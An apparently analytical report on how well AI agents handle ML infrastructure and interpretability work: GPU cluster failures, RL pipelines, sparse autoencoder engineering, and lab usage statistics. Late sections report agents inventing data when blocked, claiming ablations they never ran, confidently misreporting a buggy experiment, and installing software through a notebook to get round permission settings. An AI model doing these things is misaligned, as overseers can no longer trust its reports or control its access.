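In one real case, a job hung during model evaluation. The system found unusual traces in a pipeline of six machines, replaced the machines and restarted training. Engineers then stress-tested the removed machines for several days and found that two had defective GPU cores. Manually diagnosing another hang took more than an hour and a half. On a job with 9,600 GPUs, that delay would waste over 14,400 GPU-hours.

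Replacing machines is a good first response when a training job hangs, but a poor one when it fails with an illegal memory access. In one month of ByteDance jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs, infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs and users' code caused the other five. Users' code also caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses.

Some faulty machines keep running but return wrong numbers. To find one among 24, ByteDance reruns a reduced version of the job on six groups of four machines. If the group 12–15 returns wrong numbers, the system regroups all 24 machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, then reruns the job. If the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 then returns wrong numbers, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. This works if only one machine is faulty and its fault reappears during the rerun. Such faults are often intermittent, and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches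 only 70% of them in ByteDance's clusters.

### How often large runs fail

| Run | GPUs or similar chips | Time between interruptions | GPU-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT (2022) | 992 | At most 8 hours | At most 350 |
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 2,100 |
| Microsoft, on a new type of chip (2025) | Over 1,440 | 2.7 hours (median) | About 160 |
| Meta, a recurring job (2026) | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 3,500 |
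| Meta, an estimate for a larger cluster (2026) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 1,250 |

The OPT count comes from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Microsoft's figure comes from *SIGMA* (2025), and the last two rows come from Salpekar and colleagues. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the days between interruptions, so that jobs of different sizes can be compared. The fourth row assumes eight GPUs per server.

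*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that hardware caused 78% of them. (Wan and colleagues quote 2.78 hours between hardware failures for the same run, which implies 466 interruptions, so the figure probably includes planned stops.) At Llama 3's rate per GPU, a researcher with eight GPUs would have one unexpected interruption about every 264 days.

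Meta estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, compared with every 50 minutes if servers failed at the same rate as in the 32,000-GPU job. Recovery also takes longer as the job grows, up to 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, partly because the GPUs have to set up all their connections again. If recovery takes 10 of every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time is left for training. Salpekar and colleagues restart only the copy of the model that contains the failed machine while the others keep training, which cuts the stall to three minutes and raises productive time to 80%.

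OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Most interruptions are routine. ByteDance's system kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time. Numerical faults are rare but take much more work. They caused 37 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and engineers spent several hours to several days investigating each one before tracing them all to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

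### Reinforcement learning across machines

Reinforcement learning adds machines that generate answers and machines that test them. In the simplest arrangement, generation and training alternate on the same GPUs, as in the Miles recipe that Zhou and colleagues used as their human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 ran both at once, using three of its four GPUs for generation.

Running training and generation on separate machines means sending new weights to the generation machines after every update. A 30-billion-weight model in bf16 takes up 60 gigabytes. Opus 5.5 trained only 1.5 billion of the weights, about 3 gigabytes, and each transfer took about 0.8 seconds. A failed transfer can go unnoticed because a generation machine with old weights still produces fluent answers. The engineer can catch this by labelling every rollout with the version of the weights that produced it.

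Uneven rollout lengths waste a lot of computing. Suppose a system runs 100 rollouts at once, of which 95 take four minutes and five take 20. If it waits for all of them to finish before starting more, it uses only 24% of its capacity, because the average rollout takes 4.8 of the 20 minutes. Starting new rollouts as old ones finish avoids the waste, but some rollouts will then come from older model weights.

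A policy that runs commands also needs a sandbox for each rollout. Sandboxes usually run on CPUs, and if too many share a machine, the tests slow down and correct programs hit the time limit. The reward then depends partly on how busy the cluster is. To detect this, the engineer can regularly run a known correct solution in a sandbox and check that it still passes.

Generation tolerates failures better than training does. Rollouts are independent, so losing one generation machine costs only the rollouts on it.

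### Why this work should be hard for agents

Many faults appear only at scale. In one of Microsoft's runs, a poor choice of starting weights wasted 15 days of training and took 14 days to diagnose. *SIGMA* reports that instabilities of this kind can build up unnoticed for tens of thousands of steps and don't occur in smaller models. Shrinking the problem until it runs in seconds, as debugging advice usually recommends, therefore wouldn't reproduce them.

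Salpekar and colleagues at Meta wanted to repeat their recovery measurements to average out noise, but reruns at that scale were too expensive. On jobs that large, an agent that normally learns from dozens of quick attempts might get only one.

Evidence of what caused a fault is scattered and mixed with irrelevant messages. According to *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025), a single fault can set off thousands of secondary error messages. Much of the code is also private. ByteDance uses its own scheduler and Meta uses its own version of the standard communication library, so an agent is unlikely to have seen either in training.

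Finally, an agent's actions can do damage. Even a routine diagnostic tool once slowed a ByteDance training run by removing a limit that engineers had placed on the GPUs' clock speed. An agent with permission to delete checkpoints could do far more harm. ByteDance's method of replacing whole pipelines shows one way to reduce this risk. It often removes six or seven healthy machines along with one or two faulty ones, but this does little harm because standbys are ready and the job has about 1,200 machines. An agent that could only replace machines, retry or return to older code would be fairly safe.

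However, fixed rules already work well for those choices. Across 19 of ByteDance's large jobs, these three actions resolved 64% of failures. An agent would be most useful for the remaining 36%, but it would also get the least feedback on them.

### What agents have managed so far

The best agents can split a model across the GPUs of one machine. One task from Zhou and colleagues was to build software that serves a 320-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat SGLang, the established open-source program, while six of the 11 agents scored zero. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded with a tensor-parallel design. When the researchers made it delegate to at least five subagents, it kept a simpler pipeline on the advice of one subagent, which had warned that tensor parallelism would mean rewriting much of the system. This version earned about a fifth as much on the benchmark's simulated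 income measure. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the parallelism doesn't explain the whole gap.

In another task from the same benchmark, the agent has four hours to build an orchestrator that places 28 models on 16 GPUs across four machines and routes requests to them. The score combines how many requests met their deadlines with how much work was completed across the models. The human baseline, NVIDIA's Dynamo with a separate scheduler, scored 0.460.

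| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.510 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.217 | 0.469 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.396 | 0.121 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 0.392 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.352 | 0.171 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.237 | 0.338 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.318 | Not tested |

Two agents beat the baseline, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex, spent only 21 cents on model calls. The same model scored less than half as much in Claude Code. Each agent ran only once, so it is hard to tell how much of that difference is luck.

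Opus 5.5 measured a tenfold slowdown when models shared a GPU, so it made them take turns. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed the interference too, but put four of the largest models in one slot that used all 16 GPUs. The slot spent most of its time loading weights, and no request to those four models met its deadline.

This is good evidence that agents can design software for several machines when they can measure the result within minutes, but weak evidence about operating a large training run. The models serve separate requests, so a failure in one need not stop the others. Hardware faults would also rarely interfere, since at Llama 3's failure rate, 16 GPUs running for four hours would be interrupted about once in 800 attempts.

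OpenAI cautions that success on its NanoGPT test doesn't show an ability to run training at frontier scale, and that caveat applies here too. Astra's own training is more direct evidence, though vague. According to Axios, OpenAI says that other models had a significant role in supervising that training, which could mean either monitoring the run or grading Astra's answers.

### MLOps-Bench

Keeping a machine-learning system in service also takes a lot of routine work, such as validating incoming data and alerting someone when predictions drift. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes 212 tasks of this kind, built from 31 public codebases, and compares six agents on 187 of them. An agent completes a task only if its solution passes every test.

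| Agent program | Model | Tasks completed | Individual tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Basic agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

The 68.7% is less impressive than it looks because about 57% of the tests check that existing features still work, and an agent that changed nothing should pass those. Five of the six agents passed less than 57% of the tests, so they must have broken working features. In Codex's failed tasks, the most common problem was code that did the wrong thing (56.8%). For example, an agent might add a quality check that never rejects anything. Broken imports accounted for 20.5%.

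All four models are older than the ones in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. The tasks are changes to a single codebase, with tests that run without outside services, so if agents still fail most of them, lack of access to a large cluster can't be the only reason infrastructure work is hard.

### Agents that diagnose clusters

Language models already help with cluster failures. In *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models*, a program searches a failed job's log for the original error, and a model classifies it as an infrastructure failure, a framework error or a bug in the user's script. If hardware caused the error, the model identifies the component that probably failed, and the system starts the repair automatically.

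Diagnosing failures from logs works better for crashes than for hangs, because a hung job may write nothing to its log. Wan and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier log-reading agent. OpenAI says agents troubleshoot its research infrastructure well, but the public can't inspect those incidents.

Microsoft's *SIGMA* platform cut average recovery time from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. The platform, which Microsoft calls AI-driven, also tests machines before use and restarts jobs automatically, so it is unclear from this result how much the AI contributed.

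An agent would also have to beat very good conventional software. Meta's diagnostic program traces which GPUs are waiting for which others to find the one holding up the job, and takes less than five seconds even with 32,000 GPUs. To find a slow GPU, it looks for the one that spends the least time in collective operations, because the last GPU to arrive doesn't have to wait for the others. *Mycroft* (2025) traces the dependencies inside each collective operation and detects problems within seconds.

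Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's program by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs. The program identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest down to a few candidates. Researchers could test agents by giving them the same measurements and comparing their answers. All of these failures made the job hang, so a fair test of agents would also need to include machines that keep running but return wrong numbers.

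## Training sparse autoencoders and building interpretability tools

Suppose the flattery researcher wants to know what changed inside her model when it learned to agree with false statements. She could examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A medium-sized language model might produce 4,096 of them for each token at each layer. They are hard to interpret individually because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as praise or Portuguese text, so she could look for those that the flattery training strengthened.

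The code for an SAE is short. Most of the engineering goes into moving data, and the hardest part is telling whether the features mean anything.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the basic version, which OpenAI used as a baseline. An encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths z, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

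z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are lists of constants that the SAE learns. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, a direction that the decoder adds to the approximation in proportion to the feature's strength. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

The training loss for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty multiplied by λ. The penalty increases with each feature's activation, so the SAE learns to use only a few features at a time. Engineers usually run a sweep to choose λ.

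The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a token needs one feature with a true strength of 10, training minimises (10 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 10 − λ/2. With λ = 2 the strength comes out as 9, and a feature with a true strength of 0.8 disappears. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Standard code prevents this by resetting each direction to length 1 after every update. If an agent leaves that line out, the loss still falls and the code runs without errors.

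The TopK version has no penalty, so its loss is just the reconstruction error. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, strengths of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. Every token gets exactly k features, though, whether it is a comma or a technical term. A third version, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features, which can vary from token to token.

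### Collecting the activations

To collect activations, an engineer attaches a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point and copies the activations there. The engineer can easily choose the wrong point. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs trained at three points in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. It numbers the layers from 0, so layer 12 is the thirteenth. An SAE attached to a neighbouring layer by mistake still runs, because the layers have the same width, but it reconstructs the activations badly. The researcher can detect this by comparing the reconstruction error with the published figure.

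The data quickly become too large for one machine:

1,000,000,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 terabytes for one layer

The SAE is much smaller. With 65,536 features, its encoder and decoder together have 2 × 65,536 × 4,096 weights, or about 537 million. At 16 bytes per weight during training, they take up 8.6 gigabytes, which fits easily on one GPU.

The engineer can store the activations or rerun the model each time she needs them. If the model has 8 billion weights and the SAE reads from its middle layer, running the model that far takes roughly 8 billion operations per token, and training the SAE on the activations takes about 3.2 billion. Training ten SAEs then takes about 112 billion operations per token if she reruns the model for each one, or about 40 billion if all ten use the same activations.

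Storing the activations is therefore worthwhile if she will reuse them, but 8.2 terabytes is hard to justify for a single SAE. She can also avoid storage by training all ten SAEs at once as the model runs. If she fine-tunes the model again, the stored activations will be out of date, even though the files will still load.

When the studied model is split across several machines, a hook may capture only a slice of a layer's output, and the program must send the slices to wherever the SAE is training. At 100,000 tokens a second, one layer produces 0.8 gigabytes a second and 32 layers produce 26. The program must also join the slices in the right order. An SAE can still learn well from slices in the wrong order if the order stays the same, so the error may not show up until someone runs the model on a different number of GPUs.

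### Shuffling and normalising

Tokens from the same document have similar activations, so engineers shuffle the data to stop the SAE from learning patterns that depend on the order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this simple step became a major problem. The company's first method for large datasets gave each job a share of the shuffled output, but every job had to read all the data to find its share. By the time the training data reached 100 terabytes, shuffling took days.

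The replacement works in passes. For the 8.2 terabytes above, 82 jobs could each read 100 gigabytes, shuffle them in memory and write them out as 100 one-gigabyte files. One machine then shuffles together the first file from every job, 82 gigabytes in all, while other machines do the same with the second files, the third files and so on. The two passes read 16.4 terabytes in total, while the old method would have read 672 (82 × 8.2). Anthropic found the basic idea in a blog post, so an agent should be able to find it too. A shuffle is also easy to check on a small dataset, because every input record must appear exactly once in the output.

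Next the engineer normalises the activations, because their typical size can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude. Without this step, the same learning rate and penalty wouldn't suit every layer. McDougall and colleagues divide a layer's activations by one fixed number, then adjust the finished SAE so that it accepts raw activations. Gao and colleagues instead scale each token's activations to length 1. Using one group's SAE with the other group's scaling would still produce a list of active features, but some of them would probably be wrong.

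### Dead features and large SAEs

Many features stop activating during training. A feature that never activates has no effect on the reconstruction error, so its gradients are zero and ordinary training can't revive it. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90% of their features died. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features, only 12 million of which were alive.

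"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes two changes that solved most of the problem of dead features, which are features that have stopped activating. The first is to start each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction. The second is an auxiliary loss, which uses the dead features closest to activating (typically 512 of them) to reconstruct the error left by the live features. A small multiple of the error in that reconstruction is added to the main loss. The auxiliary loss increases compute by about 10%. The paper's largest SAE, with 16 million features, ended up with only 7% of them dead.

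At large scale, the auxiliary loss occasionally became NaN. The code then set it to zero, which is fairly safe here because this loss is only a secondary term in the training objective.

OpenAI trained that SAE on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4 and split it 512 ways. Each GPU held only some of the features, so the team had to compare activations across GPUs to find the k largest. The team also wrote kernels that skip the zeros, without which the largest runs could have been ten times slower. For GPT-4, an SAE with twice as many features needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to train fully. Each token also takes about twice as much computation to process, so total computation roughly triples.

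### Why a low loss is not enough

The training loss measures how well an SAE compresses activations. In principle, an enormous SAE could dedicate one feature to each training activation and reconstruct it perfectly with only that feature active. Gao and colleagues point out that such an SAE would be useless, because it would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret.

A better test puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much worse the model predicts text, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. A common baseline sets the layer's activations to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By this measure, OpenAI's largest SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. When compared with models trained using less compute, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's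 training compute.

Even good scores may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The quality metrics were broadly similar to those for trained models, across model sizes and layers. This is probably because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the text, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. Anyone claiming that an SAE has found something the model learned should run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights.

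Intervening on a feature gives stronger evidence that it is meaningful. When Gao and colleagues set a profanity feature in GPT-2 to negative values, the model swore much less. But one example doesn't establish that the other features are meaningful. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

### Labelling and browsing features

The features an SAE learns have no labels. In the usual automatic method for labeling them, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, then writes an explanation. To score the explanation, a model uses it to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. Explaining and scoring 65,536 features takes at least 131,000 model calls.

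The explanations are often too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method still gave a high score to an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop", because the explanation covered all the real activations and the method barely penalized the false positives.

*Automating interpretability with agents* reports that 38% of the automatic explanations for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE were faulty when checked by hand. The team then built an agent that could test its guesses and alter the model's activations. It matched the standard method's scores, and human experts scored lower than both. The experts may have written worse explanations, or the score may measure something other than explanation quality. Until someone finds out which, a higher score isn't a safe target for an agent. In *Automated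 Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) also have an agent propose competing explanations and test them with targeted prompts, but they judge the results on several measures instead of one.

Researchers also need to see the passages behind each label. Anthropic's feature browser draws examples for millions of features from 100 million tokens. In the first stage, each job takes a slice of the text and a slice of the features, and keeps the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, along with a random sample of weaker ones. A second stage combines the results. The system then has to compute how each feature responds to the words around each example, but the examples are scattered across the dataset. Anthropic added a pass that copies the activations needed for each group of features into a separate file, so later jobs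 read only what they use.

Bugs in a feature browser can also go unnoticed. If the browser highlights the token after the one that activated the feature, a feature for "not" might look like a feature for verbs. A known feature, such as one that responds to a single rare word, is a good test for this kind of bug.

### Shared tools and released SAEs

Open-source libraries now do much of this work.

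| Tool | What it provides | What the researcher still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Named hooks inside many open models | Whether it has rearranged the weights in a way that changes the activations |
| nnsight | Reading and editing activations in ordinary PyTorch models, including large ones on remote machines | Whether the edit happens at the intended layer and token |
| SAELens | Code to train, load and run SAEs | Whether the SAE matches the model, layer and scaling |
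| SAEBench | A standard set of SAE evaluations | Whether a difference is larger than the noise |
| circuit-tracer | Graphs of how features influence each other and the output | Whether changing a feature has the predicted effect |

Many researchers no longer need to train their own SAEs because they can use ones that companies have released. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. The release covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It has 12 basic SAEs for every layer (three positions, two widths and two levels of sparsity), and it includes more SAEs for the versions of Gemma 3 trained to follow instructions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025, the larger with 70 billion weights.

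Gemma Scope 2 also contains transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the output of part of a layer from its input, instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. A cross-layer transcoder does this for the whole model at once, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. The number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, and a 26-layer model needs decoder weights for 351 pairs of layers. McDougall and colleagues had to spread these weights over many devices, and they started training from finished single-layer models to save time. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

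### Whether SAEs are still a priority

Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled. In 2024, *EIS XIII* argued that Anthropic had presented attractive examples without showing that SAEs could compete with other methods for diagnosing and debugging models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks, but later released Gemma Scope 2. In the Gemma Scope 2 paper, McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs than about tracing circuits and explaining strange behaviour in real models. They also list comparisons with simple baselines as an open problem.

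Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, explains part of this change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He argues that researchers easily fool themselves and that an objective task helps them check whether an insight is true. Goodfire has since retired an SAE product, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but companies drop products for many reasons.

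Most of the engineering remains useful even if researchers stop using SAEs. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs the same hooks and storage, and the same care about which layer the activations come from.

### Agents that improve SAEs

There seems to be no public test in which an agent must build the whole pipeline for a large model. The closest evidence comes from narrower tasks, some reported by a single researcher or company.

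In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, an independent researcher let Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve SAEs on a synthetic benchmark with about 16,000 known features. The benchmark can score an SAE directly against these features, and training one takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The main score, F1, is high only if features activate when they should and not otherwise. The best existing design scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional hints. That matches the score of a classifier trained on the true answers, which the researcher had not thought an SAE could do.

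Claude based one of the improvements on a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of, turning the paper's algorithm into an encoder that refines its first estimate of the feature strengths. In follow-up experiments, using more than three rounds of refinement made the SAE explain more of the variation in the activations but match the true features less well, which showed the limits of reconstruction as a goal.

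Claude made one of the mistakes that Owen's interviewees had worried about. Because of a bug, one experiment never tested its idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running.

The gains may not carry over to real language models. The researcher suspects that Claude tuned its design too closely to one synthetic model, and the new encoder seemed to break on real models at its original setting. SAEBench gives noisy and sometimes contradictory results on real models, so properly testing one change can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. An independent researcher may not be able to afford that test, even for an idea that takes only 20 minutes to score on synthetic data. The researcher doubts that Claude would have done as well working on real models, which fits the feedback explanation,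 but nobody has run the comparison.

### Agents that search for features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested how well agents use a trained SAE. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax forms, and has to find the feature that best matches it among 131,072. It can write its own test sentences and see which features they activate. Ten agents each tried all 20 concepts three times.

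| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

Rank measures how strongly the chosen feature responds relative to all the others, and compares this with the same measure for the expert's chosen feature. Selectivity is 100 if every text that fits the concept activates the feature more than every text that doesn't. Steering measures how far the model's answers move towards the concept when the evaluator adds the feature's direction to the model's activations.

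Agents came close to the expert on selectivity but were far behind on steering. The interface let them measure activations but not steer the model, so they had to choose a feature for steering without trying it, while some of the expert features came from public steering presets. Tan and colleagues treat the steering result as a weakness in the agents, but a fairer test would give agents the steering tool too.

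A good feature can also get a low overall score. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0) and separated the texts perfectly, but it responded weakly, so it scored 4 for rank and only 64 overall.

The mistakes in reading results are more worrying. In two cases, the agent designed a useful test and then ignored the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, and submitted its chosen feature even though it responded more to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, dismissed a strong response to a medical history that contained no symptoms. Claude Opus 5 did very well on another task, where it noticed that a promising feature for cats also responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", concluded that the feature was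 detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in work that involved more coding. Their agent had to explain what 163 parts of 84 small models do by writing experiments with helper functions built on TransformerLens. The models were semi-synthetic, so the right answers were known.

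| Language model | Code that ran without an error | Parts given the right type | Whole task described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 79% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 62% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 74% | 63% |

Always guessing the most common of the five types would have been right 44% of the time. The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but went wrong when testing it, through incomplete plans or code errors. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans but the least reliable code. An incomplete plan is more dangerous than a code error because the test can run without errors and still support a wrong explanation. Current models are ahead of all four, so they probably make code errors less often.

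### Goodfire's research agent

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes the company's own daily use of research agents. Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, a DNA model, an SAE for that model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked the agent to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire's researchers had already reported that feature in a paper, so the result was easy to confirm, but most open-ended searches have no published answer to compare with.

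Goodfire's main practical lesson was to let the agent work in a notebook, which keeps the model in memory between commands. If loading a model takes five minutes and each test takes ten seconds, ten tests take about 52 minutes as separate scripts and about seven in a notebook. But a notebook also keeps changes from earlier tests, such as a hook that still alters the model. It can also be a security risk, because an agent sometimes used the notebook to install software when permission settings blocked the usual way.

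The agents were too optimistic about their results. They invented data when a bug blocked them, described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", and accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. Goodfire had other models review the work, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. These are anecdotes about older models, without error rates. Goodfire suggests that many of the problems will fade as models improve.

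A reviewer that reads only the final report can't tell whether the experiments it describes were run. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on checking such research, describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies (removing part of a model to see what changes) when their code showed they hadn't. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) therefore proposes judging interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the write-up. This would expose a missing ablation, but if the code contains a faulty hook, rerunning it will give the same wrong answer.

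## How agents fare in laboratories' daily research work

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how their own staff use agents. The figures suggest that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty as in the benchmarks, apparently with the exception of infrastructure. However, they mostly measure how much work agents did, not how much of it was correct.

### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. It calculates agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all its agents, including subagents that other agents start, and dividing by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreads it as more than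 three days of research output. The ratio measures running time, so three agents that spend eight hours pursuing the same mistaken idea add three agent-workdays even though they produce no research.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of tasks to categorize the tokens that agents produced. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens.

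Token counts are a poor measure of how important a task is, though. An agent that checks a training log every five minutes and writes 200 tokens each time produces 57,600 tokens a day, while an agent that talks a researcher out of a bad experiment might need only 500. The growth in monitoring also doesn't show that agents notice when a run has crashed. One agent in *ResearchGym* failed to notice this.

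Researchers at OpenAI also ask their colleagues for help less often. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Posts fell in one of the main technical support channels too, and OpenAI knows of no matching rise in another channel run by people. This is the company's best evidence of how well agents handle infrastructure problems, because a researcher whose job won't start has a strong reason to keep asking for help until it does. But the decline doesn't measure how well agents handle silent bugs, which researchers wouldn't have posted about, and it may include cases where researchers accepted a poor workaround from an agent.

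OpenAI also reports agents' success rates, as judged by its automated classifier, for tasks grouped by how long a person would have needed. These rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

That share covers only the successes, so it doesn't give the chance that an agent finishes such a task alone. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, and 55% of the successes needed help, they would have completed 27% of all the tasks unaided (0.60 × 0.45). The share also counts a one-line correction the same as a complete change of plan.

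### Anthropic's success rates

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter definition of success, counting a session only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

A Claude model judges the sessions and, like OpenAI's classifier, may miss silent bugs because people don't correct mistakes they haven't noticed. Staff may also have changed which tasks they delegate. A 50-point rise probably still reflects real improvement.

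In one of two infrastructure examples Anthropic gives, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

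In the other example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the estimate doesn't measure time the company saved. In both cases the agent had a check as clear as any benchmark's: whether the job ran without crashing in the first, and whether the error count fell in the second.

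Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they enter Anthropic's codebase. When the company applied this review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because engineers had missed those bugs, but the review would still have let about two-thirds of them through. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code grows.

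### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgement as well as execution, using 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64% of cases and the older Opus 4.5's in 51%.

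Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose every moment in daily work belongs to one of these two groups, and that a share w are detours. The judge would then prefer the model in this share of cases:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

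This is above half only if w is more than 0.68, so the model's judgement would be better than the researchers' only if they were going astray at more than about two-thirds of moments. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is stronger evidence that newer models are improving than that they choose better than researchers.

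### The R&D Automation Index

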